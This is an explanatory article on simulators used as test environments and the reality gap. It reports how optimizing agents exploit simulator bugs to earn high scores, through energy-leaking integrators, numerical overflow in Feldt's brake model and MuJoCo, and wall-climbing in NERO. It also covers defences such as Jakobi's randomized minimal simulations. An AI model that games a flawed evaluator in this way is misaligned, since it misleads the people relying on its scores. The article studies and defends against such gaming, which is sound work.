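# Simulators as substitute test environments and agents that exploit simulator flaws

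## What a simulator stands in for when it is used as a test

In robotics and machine learning, a simulator is a program that computes what would happen if an agent acted in a target environment, and researchers use it in place of that environment. Engineers train walking robots, robot hands and drones in simulators before risking the real machines, and also use simulators to judge which of several control programs is best. Every simulator leaves some things out and gets others wrong, so a search for high simulated scores may find a real solution to the task, or it may find behaviour that scores well because of an error in the simulator.

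In experiments with one small four-legged robot, some gaits that did well in a simulator also did well on the floor, and others did not. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes gaits defined by two numbers, which set the sine waves driving the robot's eight motors. An evolutionary algorithm searched in the simulator for the gait that covered the most distance in ten seconds. Over ten searches, the winning gaits averaged 1.29 m in the simulator and 0.41 m on the floor. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports a different search on the same robot, which also favoured gaits predicted to behave similarly in the simulator and on the floor. Its gait covered 1.19 m in the simulator and 1.09 m on the floor. Choosing by simulated distance alone would therefore have favoured the gaits that did worse on the floor.

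Mouret and colleagues had only two numbers to vary, so they could map the whole range of gaits, with 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four peaks, but the real one had a single important peak. The maps agreed around one simulated peak, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. Gaits in one corner of the map did very well in the simulator but very badly on the robot.

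### Policies, rewards and rollouts

A policy, called a controller in older robotics papers, is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting position to a stopping point. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring policies or designs. Evolutionary algorithms are optimizers that keep a population of candidates and make altered copies of the better ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, towards actions that have earned more reward.

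In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot, the Minitaur, by reinforcement learning. The policy read measurements such as the tilt of the body and chose a target position for each leg. The reward at each step was the distance the body moved forward, minus 0.008 times the energy the motors used. A rollout ended after 1,000 steps, about six seconds, or earlier if the robot lost its balance. The optimizer ran 25 rollouts, updated the policy, and repeated this until it had run seven million simulated steps.

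### Why researchers do not simply use the robot

In 1994 Floreano and Mondada evolved a program that steered a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles, and they tested every candidate program on the robot itself. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, used their experiment as an example of how long such testing takes. Its 100 generations took 39 minutes each, or 65 hours in all. At that pace a thousand generations would take about four weeks, and a million would take 74 years. Jakobi also noted that something has to return the robot to its starting place, keep it powered and record its score without a person standing by, and that machines break down under continuous battering.

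Simulation avoids most of the time, wear and risk of testing on a physical robot. The search that found the successful quadruped gait used 200,000 simulated evaluations and 11 tests on the robot. At ten seconds each, the simulated evaluations would have taken 23 days of continuous walking on the real robot. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) adds that simulation causes no wear, can run many copies at once, and gives access to robots that a laboratory has not bought. Simulation is also safer, because a learning robot often falls over and each fall can damage it.

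A simulator can also repeat a trial exactly, which no physical set-up can. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason researchers use simulators to compare methods as well as to train robots.

### Notation for the score and the gap

Let π stand for a policy, M for an environment and R for a reward. V(π; M, R) is the expected score of π in M under R, which means the average, over many rollouts, of the total reward that the policy collects:

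V(π; M, R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states of the world, a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions the policy takes in them, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For the quadruped, V is the average distance it travels in ten seconds.

Write M for the real environment and M̂ for its simulator. The reality gap of a policy is

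V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R),

the simulated score minus the real one. For the gaits that came from simulation alone it was 0.88 m, and for the gait that transferred it was 0.10 m. The robot and the task were the same, so the gap belongs to a policy and a simulator together, and nobody can quote one gap for a simulator as a whole.

Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the "performance gap", take its absolute value, and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments themselves. The sign is worth keeping because a positive gap means the policy performs better in simulation than in reality, the error that leads people to deploy a bad policy on a robot. The gap can also be negative. The Minitaur, for example, trotted at about 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s on the ground.

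A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, because a robot that stands still scores zero in both simulation and reality. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did its task in reality, regardless of how its behaviour there compared with the simulation. A policy meets his criterion if V(π; M, R) is high enough for the purpose, even if the gap is sizeable.

Simulator exploitation means scoring well through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Jakobi explained that a programmer models some features of the world with care but fills the places in between with arbitrary values and processes, because the program has to return an answer in every situation. A policy that depends on this filler will probably fail on the robot. This can happen without any intention, because the optimizer only compares scores, and a score doesn't show which part of the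 program produced it. A large gap between the simulated and real scores is evidence of exploitation but not proof, since a worn motor or a slippery floor can also lower the real score. For the quadruped, Mouret and colleagues attributed most of the gap to contact models too crude to reproduce slipping feet, and to fast, unstable gaits in which small errors grow.

(A high score for the wrong behaviour can also come from a badly chosen R, which would mislead the optimizer even in a perfect simulator.)

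### Training ground and examination

People use simulators to train policies and to test them. In training, an optimizer uses the simulator's scores to improve a policy. In testing, the simulator scores a finished policy, and people read that score as an estimate of how the policy will do in reality. An error in the training simulator may produce a poor policy, which an independent test can still catch, but an error in the test simulator makes the estimate itself wrong.

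Using one simulator for both jobs removes the independent test. By the definition of the gap, the simulated score of any policy is its real score plus its gap:

V(π; M̂, R) = V(π; M, R) + gap(π)

The optimizer searches for policies with a high simulator score. That score is the policy's performance in the real environment plus the gap between simulated and real performance, so the optimizer can raise it by increasing either term. Testing the winning policy in the same simulator gives the same total, including the same gap. More rollouts estimate the total more precisely but don't show how much of it comes from each term.

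An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows the danger of testing only in simulation. They trained three groups of 100 trotting policies each: one in a basic simulator, one in the same simulator with random shoves, and one in a simulator with random shoves and corrected motors and time delays. They then ran the three policies with the highest simulated scores from each group three times each on the robot. All nine had done well enough in simulation to pass a test there, but only the three from the corrected simulator performed about as well on the robot as they had in training. The other six did poorly.

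The surest way to catch behaviour that exploits a simulator's flaws is to test it on the real robot. Testing in a second simulator is cheaper but weaker, because it helps only where the second simulator's errors differ from the first's. Collins and colleagues describe work by Eaton, who evolved behaviour for a humanoid robot in one simulator and then used another to remove the programs that had exploited unrealistic situations in the first.

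Simulator errors can also cause a sound policy to fail a test. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) traces failed episodes in robot benchmarks to contacts that the physics engine PhysX reported but that never happened.

### Where the two environments can differ

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between a simulator and its target into four kinds, which follow the order of events in one step of a rollout.

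- Observations differ when the simulator hands the policy a complete and exact account of the world, while the robot has partial views from noisy sensors. Adding noise to the simulator helps only so far. Many simulators use one fixed noise level, whereas the error of a real depth camera, for example, changes with distance.
- Actions differ when the simulator offers a coarse set of movements or carries out each command at once. Real motors and electronics take time. On the Minitaur the delay between a command from the policy and the sensor reading of its effect was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds, and the unmodified simulator assumed none.
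- The next state differs when the same action in the same situation leads to different results. Wrong masses or friction values cause this, and so do missing physical effects and numerical error.
- Rewards differ when the simulator computes them from information that nobody has in reality, or when designers work out the reward by watching the simulator and so miss cases that it never produces. The Minitaur's reward counted the movement of its body, and the robot had no sensor for its own position.

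The last kind does not fit the notation well, because the notation uses the same R for both the simulated and real scores. If the simulated reward depends on facts that real instruments cannot supply, the two scores no longer measure quite the same thing, and someone has to build an outside measurement before the difference between them is meaningful.

A simulator can produce a plausible score even when it gets the next state wrong. Collins and colleagues had a robot arm push a light plastic cube along a table, recorded the motion with 24 cameras, and repeated the same commands in several simulators, mostly at their default settings. The real cube slid 9.75 cm and turned by less than one degree. The simulated cube slid 11.4 cm in the engine MuJoCo and 8.7 cm in one version of the engine Bullet, but in both it also tipped over by 90 degrees. A reward based only on distance would have rated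 these two simulations as the most accurate of the set. In another simulator, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. The simulators reproduced the arm's movement much better, and the researchers concluded that contact between objects was the unsolved part.

### How a physics engine computes a step

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion. It advances the simulated world in short time steps, and *ComFree-Sim* (2026) divides a typical step into three stages. Collision detection finds which bodies touch or overlap, where, and how deeply. Contact resolution then computes the pushes and friction between them and the resulting velocities. Finally, numerical integration moves the bodies. In the simplest case, a body's new position is its old position plus its velocity times the length of the step.

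Each stage involves a compromise. The engine checks nothing between steps, so a ball that travels at 5 m/s with a step of 0.01 seconds jumps 5 cm at a time and can pass through a 2 cm board. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time. *CENIC* (2025) points out that Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and other common robot simulators use a stepping method from computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The paper lists objects passing through each other, rattling, and unstable contact forces among the method's faults. Engines also save time by replacing detailed shapes with simpler ones when they check for collisions.

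Contact is the hardest stage. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) distinguishes between rigid and compliant models. In rigid models, bodies never deform, and the engine must solve a system of constraints that takes a lot of computation. In compliant models, overlapping bodies push each other apart like stiff springs, which requires very short time steps. Engines use approximations in both cases, and *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) found that some common ones can severely widen the reality gap.

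Simulated bodies can also overlap, which real solid objects never do. The engine then pushes them apart, and the push can add speed that has no physical source. In a stress test from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Bullet expelled a can from a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 m/s with default settings and at 10.22 m/s with its error correction turned up. If the can left straight upwards, it would rise about 5 cm at the first speed and more than 5 m at the second.

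The PhysX failures began when the engine reported overlaps that did not exist. In a task where a robot places a can in a basket, the engine reported a typical overlap of 21.5 mm when the can had moved less than 1 mm. In the episodes the researchers traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. A fixed threshold in the engine's contact check caused the error. After a repair, the number of episodes in which a scripted expert program ran into a false contact on this task fell from 18 to 1.

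## Virtual creatures and other designs that exploited errors in physics code

Errors in physics code can spoil a good rollout, as the false contacts in PhysX did, but they can also raise a score. An early example comes from computer graphics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute film by Karl Sims, shows figures made of blocks that swim, jump, follow a light and compete for a green cube. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to generate the creatures and their movements, and it also produced creatures that moved by exploiting bugs in his physics code.

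### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a controller that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The body and the controller evolved together, so the search could change the size and number of the blocks and how they moved. A typical population held 300 creatures. The program tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered or combined copies of the survivors. Over 100 generations, this produces more than 24,000 creatures.

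For swimming, the program switched off gravity, added a drag like that of water, and scored how fast the creature's centre of mass travelled. Speed near the end of the trial counted for more, so that a single push at the start would not win. For jumping, one measure was the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reached. (In early trials on land, tall creatures scored well by falling over, but that was a fault in the scoring and not in the physics.)

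*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts co-written by Sims, describes two bugs. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds, because the simulator updated their motion with a simple method whose errors built up when parts moved fast. The other bug was in the collision code, which threw a jumper into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way.

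Both bugs were easy to see for anyone watching the creatures move, and Sims kept some of the footage as a reel of "bloopers". After he patched the code, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics. The system he published in 1994 used a more accurate update method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the time step accordingly. The system also shortened the step when two bodies began to overlap too deeply. These changes were probably the patches, which Lehman and colleagues mention but do not describe.

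### Why twitching gained energy

The simple method was explicit Euler, which updates a body from its position and velocity at the start of each step and ignores how the forces change during the step.

A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and h the length of a time step. The spring pulls it back with an acceleration of ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster swing. One Euler step gives

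x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

For a weight of 1 kg, the energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). With no friction it should never change. Putting the new position and velocity into the same formula gives

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = [1 + (ωh)²]E

The terms containing xv cancel, and the energy grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing.

Suppose ω = 10 and h = 0.02 seconds, and someone pulls the weight out by 1 m and lets go. The starting energy is 50 joules. The Euler method calculates the new position from the starting velocity, which is zero, so the weight stays at 1 m. But the method also gives the weight a speed of 2 m/s, which raises the energy to 52 joules. A real weight would have moved in to 0.98 m by then, and its kinetic energy would have come from the spring.

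A gain of 4% per step compounds quickly at 50 steps per second. The table shows the energy after one second, from a starting value of 1. The last column includes drag that slows the weight by 1 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed. Its figures are averages over a swing.

| ω | Swings per second | Energy without drag | Energy with drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
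| 10 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1,670 | 700 |

The correct answers in every row are 1 without drag and 0.37 with it. At ω = 1 the method is nearly right, so a programmer who checked only slow movements would see little error. At ω = 10 the energy grows about sevenfold in a second without drag and nearly triples with it. With drag, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − ch + (ωh)², where c is the strength of the drag, so the weight gains energy whenever ω²h is greater than c. In a simulator like this, a creature that twitches fast enough gains more energy from the error than it loses to the water.

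This model simplifies what Sims saw. His creatures had several joints and muscles that supplied their own energy, and the model does not explain how they turned the extra energy into forward motion. The 0.02-second step is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the published system usually took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second.

The creatures' design probably made twitching easy to evolve. Their controllers could include ready-made oscillators, so rhythmic movement needed very little evolution. In the published system, a joint's strength also depended on the cross-section of the parts it joined, while their weight depended on their volume. Halving every dimension of a part cut its strength to a quarter and its weight to an eighth. This doubled the force per kilogram, so small parts could shake faster than large ones.

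Halving the step size h would have roughly halved how fast the energy grew, but doubled the number of steps to compute. According to *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes a later project, Sims said the physics simulation already took more than 95% of the computing time and was the hardest part of the program to write.

Some simulators still use long time steps. Acrobot, a standard learning task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, has a default step of 0.2 seconds. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a method that checks simulators by looking for quantities that should stay constant, such as energy. The method could not recover the pendulum's energy from its motion at Acrobot's default step, so the researchers first had to recompute the motion with shorter steps.

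### Soft robots that shrank

Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator set the time step automatically, using shorter steps for robots with more cells on the assumption that they would be less stable. This saved computing time, but it also meant that the search could affect the accuracy of the physics by changing a robot's size.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

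Some made-up numbers show why the longer step helped. A cell moving down at 0.5 m/s can sink at most 1 mm into the ground in a 0.002-second step, but 10 mm in a 0.02-second step. If the engine pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to a hundred times as much. A cell would have to use that energy to press into a real floor, but in the simulator it sank in without using any.

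Cheney's team adjusted the physics by increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing the time-step formula so that cells sank in less. They also raised the minimum size of a robot, which ruled out the bodies that had exploited the loophole.

### An aircraft brake and a carbon model

In 1997 Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a brake that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program would stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

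Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it found almost perfect programs nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and turned to the simulator. The programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does when it passes its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft and gave the programs perfect scores for gentleness.

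A program would lose points for pressing a little too hard, but it got the best score if it pressed hard enough to overflow the calculation, which in reality would have been one of the worst results. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a repair, but they say the experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software, an idea that later grew into a research field.

A similar problem arose when William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, like the football-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search scored each arrangement by the energy the model calculated. The search found arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms were at the same point in space.

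Real atoms repel each other strongly when they come very close. A formula can fit their behaviour at ordinary distances and still go wrong at tiny ones. One well-known example, the Buckingham potential, gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = Ae^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first part stands for repulsion and the second for attraction. As r shrinks towards zero, the repulsion levels off at A, but the attraction grows without limit, so the formula gives two atoms at the same point an infinitely low energy. The physicists may have used a different formula, but theirs failed in the same kind of place. Tests on realistic molecules would not have revealed the fault, because atoms in realistic molecules never get that close.

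The physicists patched the model to stop atoms from sharing a point and ran the search again. The new results also had very low energy, but they exploited another error in the model and broke a different law of physics. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

This case fits the definition of simulator exploitation better than the category of badly chosen scores, where Lehman and colleagues place it because the energy model was itself the score. The physicists did want low energy, but the model incorrectly predicted which arrangements had it.

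### Shared engines and the half-cheetah

Sims recommended that later projects use an existing physics library instead of writing their own. This saves a lot of work, and many users can find and report bugs in the same code, though some bugs remain. In the 2005 video game NERO, players could train robot characters to walk around walls. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls instead. They were exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine, which the developers had to fix.

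Many reinforcement learning experiments use the physics engine MuJoCo. In one of its standard tasks, half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged figure has to run forward as fast as it can. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained half-cheetah agents that encountered a bug in MuJoCo.

Zhang and colleagues' agents used neural networks to predict what would happen after each action. An agent tried out many sequences of actions on these networks and picked one with a high predicted reward. It then acted in the MuJoCo simulator, which produced the actual score and more data for the networks. Methods like this have many settings, such as how far ahead the agent plans and how quickly the networks learn. Experts usually choose these settings by hand, but Zhang and colleagues had a computer search for them and judged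 each choice by the average score of the agent's three most recent trials.

This combined two searches. The agent looked for actions that would earn a high reward, and an outer search looked for settings that made the agent better at finding them. The best settings far outperformed the expert's, and in one experiment the agent became so successful that, in the researchers' words, it "breaks down" the simulator. They traced the failure to a MuJoCo bug that caused a numerical overflow, in which numbers become too large for the computer to handle.

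The plot of the half-cheetah's scores has a scale that runs to 50,000. Each rollout had 1,000 steps, so a score of 50,000 would average 50 points per step. The reward was based on forward speed, and if that speed was measured in metres per second, a half-cheetah with this score would have been running at about 180 km/h.

The overflow is weaker evidence of exploitation than Sims's twitching. It may have helped the agent run faster, or it may only have appeared because the agent was already moving at an extreme speed. Zhang and colleagues marked the affected evaluations on their graph. These marks warn readers about the scores, but fixing the bug would require changing MuJoCo.

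Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, later discussed the result in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. He sees exploitation as a form of over-optimization, in which a strong search finds odd features of a simulator and uses them to produce powerful behaviour. He also points out that some exploits, such as those that rely on overflow, are impossible on a real robot.

### How much the anecdotes can prove

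Most of these cases come from one collection. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions, and selected a set of "greatest hits", which they present as 32 anecdotes. People whose experiments went as planned had no reason to write in. The collection is good evidence that searches exploit errors in physics code, and that they have done so with several kinds of simulator, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which it did not.

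A newer collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It presents 26 anecdotes from machine learning, 16 of them new. In one of its physics cases, agents playing hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world pushed ramps through the walls. In another, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over, and the humanoid learned to lie down and push itself along with its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues count this as exploiting a weakness in the environment, but sliding on the hips does not obviously break any law of physics.

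Sims wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaked energy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same word about reinforcement learning exploiting errors in learned simulators. The anecdotes don't support a claim that strong. A search can exploit an error only if its candidates run into it and it raises their score.

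Some simulator errors make the task harder instead of easier, and these can be more difficult to notice. When Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm in 1996, a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around to turn the whole robot. The researchers found the bug because evolution was taking five times as long as before.

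*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an error that stayed hidden for longer. The researchers trained a policy to steer a small aircraft towards moving targets, in a simulator that made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy still learned to intercept targets, and later did so in real flights. The researchers discovered the bug only after those flights. When they corrected the simulator, the policy's simulated performance fell slightly, because it had been trained on an aircraft that turned less easily.

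## Jakobi's robots and the use of noise to cross the reality gap

Sims's creatures never had to work outside a computer, but a robot's control program does. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), the roboticist Brooks warned that it was "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real motors and sensors behave differently from simulated ones. He added that a real sensor gives at best a fuzzy version of what it is meant to measure.

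*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) reports that early attempts to move programs from a simulator to a robot had mixed results. One group evolved programs in a very crude model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Another group's programs for the Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Floreano and Mondada used, also transferred badly, although a few more generations of evolution on the robot fixed them. Yamauchi and Beer did better with a simulator from their robot's manufacturer. Their programs recognized landmarks almost as well on the robot as in simulation.

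Husbands and Harvey had argued in 1992 that a useful simulator needed careful measurements of the robot and realistic noise throughout. They also suggested adding more noise than the real robot had. A program that could cope with this "envelope of noise" might also cope with the simulator's mistakes.

### Three levels of noise

To test these ideas, Jakobi and colleagues built a simulator from measurements of a Khepera. The robot is 5.8 cm across and has two wheels and eight infrared sensors, which send out light and measure how much of it comes back from nearby objects. For each sensor, the simulator traced ten rays across a half-circle and added up their contributions:

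I = Σ cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the nearest object along ray i, and θᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor. The researchers chose the constants a and b (3,515 and −91.4) to fit real readings. They also modelled the program that keeps the Khepera's wheels close to the requested speed. The constants that best matched the robot's movements were the same ones the robot used.

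There were two tasks. In the first, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting four cylinders. Its score was

F = V(1 − √D)

where V measured the speed of the wheels and D measured how far the robot favoured turning one way over the other. Small corrections to the left and right cancelled out in D, but a steady bias added up. In the second task, the robot had to drive towards a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena.

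The researchers evolved neural networks for each task at three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and double that level. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30 runs. A run tested 1,000 networks in two 20-second trials each, or about 11 hours of simulated driving. On the obstacle task, a run took 40 minutes to compute.

The researchers then gave each evolved network two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The table shows the averages, along with the lowest and highest marks for the match.

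| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with the robot | Range of match marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| Seeking light | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

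Measured noise scored highest in every comparison. Over both tasks, the average mark for match between simulation and reality was 7.9 with measured noise, 5.9 with none and 6.1 with double noise. But the ranges overlap, each average comes from only five networks, and the marks were the researchers' own opinions. The researchers don't report hiding the noise level from the people who gave the marks. Neither the match mark nor the behaviour mark directly measured how well the robot did its task. One light-seeker got 10 for match because the robot moved just as it had in simulation, but only 5 for behaviour quality.

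One network evolved without noise to avoid obstacles always turned the simulated robot through exactly 90 degrees, which let it circle the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path and eventually hit obstacles on the side where the network could not sense them.

A light-seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received barely enough light to register, and with little noise they never drove both wheels at once. The extra noise in the simulator sometimes pushed both readings up together, which moved the robot forwards. On the real robot, the same network jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed into the rear wall. Its quality mark was 7, but its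 match mark was 2.

Both networks exploited the simulator, one by relying on perfect repetition and the other on noise that the real robot did not have, so adding more noise is not a safe way to cover a simulator's errors. Jakobi and colleagues called the support for the envelope of noise inconclusive. They did show that Brooks had been too pessimistic about at least one robot, but they thought he had probably been writing about rather different machines, and that the Khepera was easier to simulate than most.

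### Why variation between trials discourages exploitation

In the double-noise runs, the extra noise was present in every trial, so a network could rely on it. In his 1997 paper, Jakobi proposed changing the simulator between trials so that a network could not rely on anything the designer had made up.

In Jakobi's method, the designer first lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour should depend on, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. Jakobi called this list the base set, and the parts of the simulator that model it the base-set aspects. The rest of the simulator is made-up filler, which he called the implementation aspects.

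A model of something real can also contain filler. Suppose a designer knows that a camera pixel pointed at a black wall returns a number between 0 and 13. The simulator has to produce specific numbers, so it might return 7 every time or pick uniformly from the range. The range belongs to the base set, but the way the simulator picks numbers from it is an implementation aspect unless the real camera behaves the same way.

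A policy is *base-set exclusive* if it depends only on base-set aspects. It is *base-set robust* if it still works when the real interactions differ somewhat from the simulated ones. Jakobi argued that a policy with both properties will work on the robot. Errors in the made-up parts of the simulator cannot affect such a policy, and it can tolerate the errors in the rest.

This part of the argument is almost true by definition. It is harder to get an optimizer to find such policies. To do this, Jakobi scored each policy over several trials. The program picks new values for the implementation aspects at the start of each trial, so a policy that depends on one of these values will do well in some trials and badly in others.

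A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose a policy exploits one setting of the filler, scoring H when that setting comes up and L when it does not. If the setting comes up in a fraction p of the trials, the average score is

pH + (1 − p)L

A policy that ignores the filler scores S every time. Suppose H is 200, L is 50 and S is 150. In an ordinary simulator the setting never changes, so p is 1 and the exploiting policy scores 200, which beats 150. If the setting comes up in only one trial in five, the exploiting policy averages 80 and does worse than the policy that ignores the filler.

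The same formula shows a weakness in averaging a policy's scores. A policy that exploits a bug can have the highest average even if the bug rarely works, as long as the score is enormous when it does. If H were 10,000 in this example, the exploiting policy would average 2,040. Jakobi's tasks limited how much a policy could score in one trial, which prevented this problem. The score from an energy leak like the one in Sims's simulated water might not have such a limit.

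The base-set aspects also change between trials, but by smaller amounts, roughly matching the designer's estimate of the model's errors. If the simulated robot pulls to the left in one trial and to the right in the next, a policy that drives without checking its sensors will sometimes hit a wall, while one that keeps correcting its course can do well in every trial. The second policy will probably also cope with the real wheels, as long as their behavior falls within the range simulated.

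This is why a crude simulator can be good enough. A less accurate model needs more variation to cover its errors, which makes it harder for evolution to find a policy that scores well in every trial. With too much variation, evolution finds none, but the designer sees that failure in the simulator, before anyone risks damaging a robot. Designers can therefore model only the interactions that the task needs, as simply as possible. Jakobi called the result a *minimal simulation*.

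In a draft from March 1997, Jakobi wrote that policies that did reliably well in such a simulator were "guaranteed" to cross the reality gap. He was more cautious in the published version, where he called his guidelines very general and wrote that they would not work every time.

### A simulator for a memory task

Jakobi's first test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. At the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been, so it needed some kind of memory.

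His simulator did not contain a T-shaped maze. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as in a long, straight corridor. The program therefore simulated one corridor with a light in it. When the robot had driven far enough, the program turned it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall, where it could go left or right. The base set had three members:

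- how the robot moves in response to motor signals
- how the infrared sensors respond to the walls of a straight corridor
- how the light sensors respond to bright light and to ordinary room light

The movement model ignored momentum and took very little computation. Each wheel's speed in centimetres per second was its motor signal multiplied by 0.8, and the program updated the robot's position ten times a second. If the signals were 10 and 5, the wheels would run at 8 and 4 cm/s and travel 0.8 and 0.4 cm in one step. The robot would move forward by the average of those distances, 0.6 cm, and turn by their difference, 0.4 cm, divided by 5.2 cm, or about 4.4 degrees.

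The infrared model used a table of 80 distances, for eight sensors at ten angles in a corridor 20 cm wide. The program scaled these distances to the robot's actual position. A sensor gave its highest reading if the scaled distance w was less than b and zero if it was greater than a. In between, the reading was a fraction of the maximum:

(a − w)/(a − b)

With typical values of a = 9 and b = 5, a sensor pointing straight at a wall 7 cm from the robot's centre would give half its maximum reading. One more line of code handled the light sensors, and the whole simulator took about 300 lines.

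At the start of the second corridor, the wall behind the robot was continuous in the simulator, but in the real maze it had an opening where the robot had just come through. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from this part of the wall as filler and made them unreliable. The table lists what else changed between trials.

| Part of the simulator | Variation between trials | Type of aspect |
|---|---|---|
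| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2–12 cm | Implementation |
| Length of the first corridor | 40–60 cm | Implementation |
| Width of the corridors | 13–23 cm | Implementation |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead | Implementation |
| Infrared readings from the wall behind the robot | High, low or random | Implementation |
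| Wheel speeds | An offset that made the robot curve | Base set |
| Infrared response | a from 7.1 to 10.1, b from 4.1 to 6.1 | Base set |

These changes prevented several shortcuts. If the first corridor had always been 50 cm long, for example, a policy could have prepared to turn after a fixed time. The infrared model also varied so much that the reading for a wall 7 cm away could be anywhere from 3% to 78% of the maximum, depending on the values of a and b in that trial. So a policy could not use an exact reading to judge its distance from the wall, but it could still steer away from the side with the stronger reading.

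Each policy had ten trials of 15 seconds. Its score was the distance it travelled plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way, averaged over the ten trials. Good policies appeared within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours to compute. With 300 evaluations per generation, the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

Jakobi then ran one typical network on a Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulator.

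### Triangles, squares and eight legs

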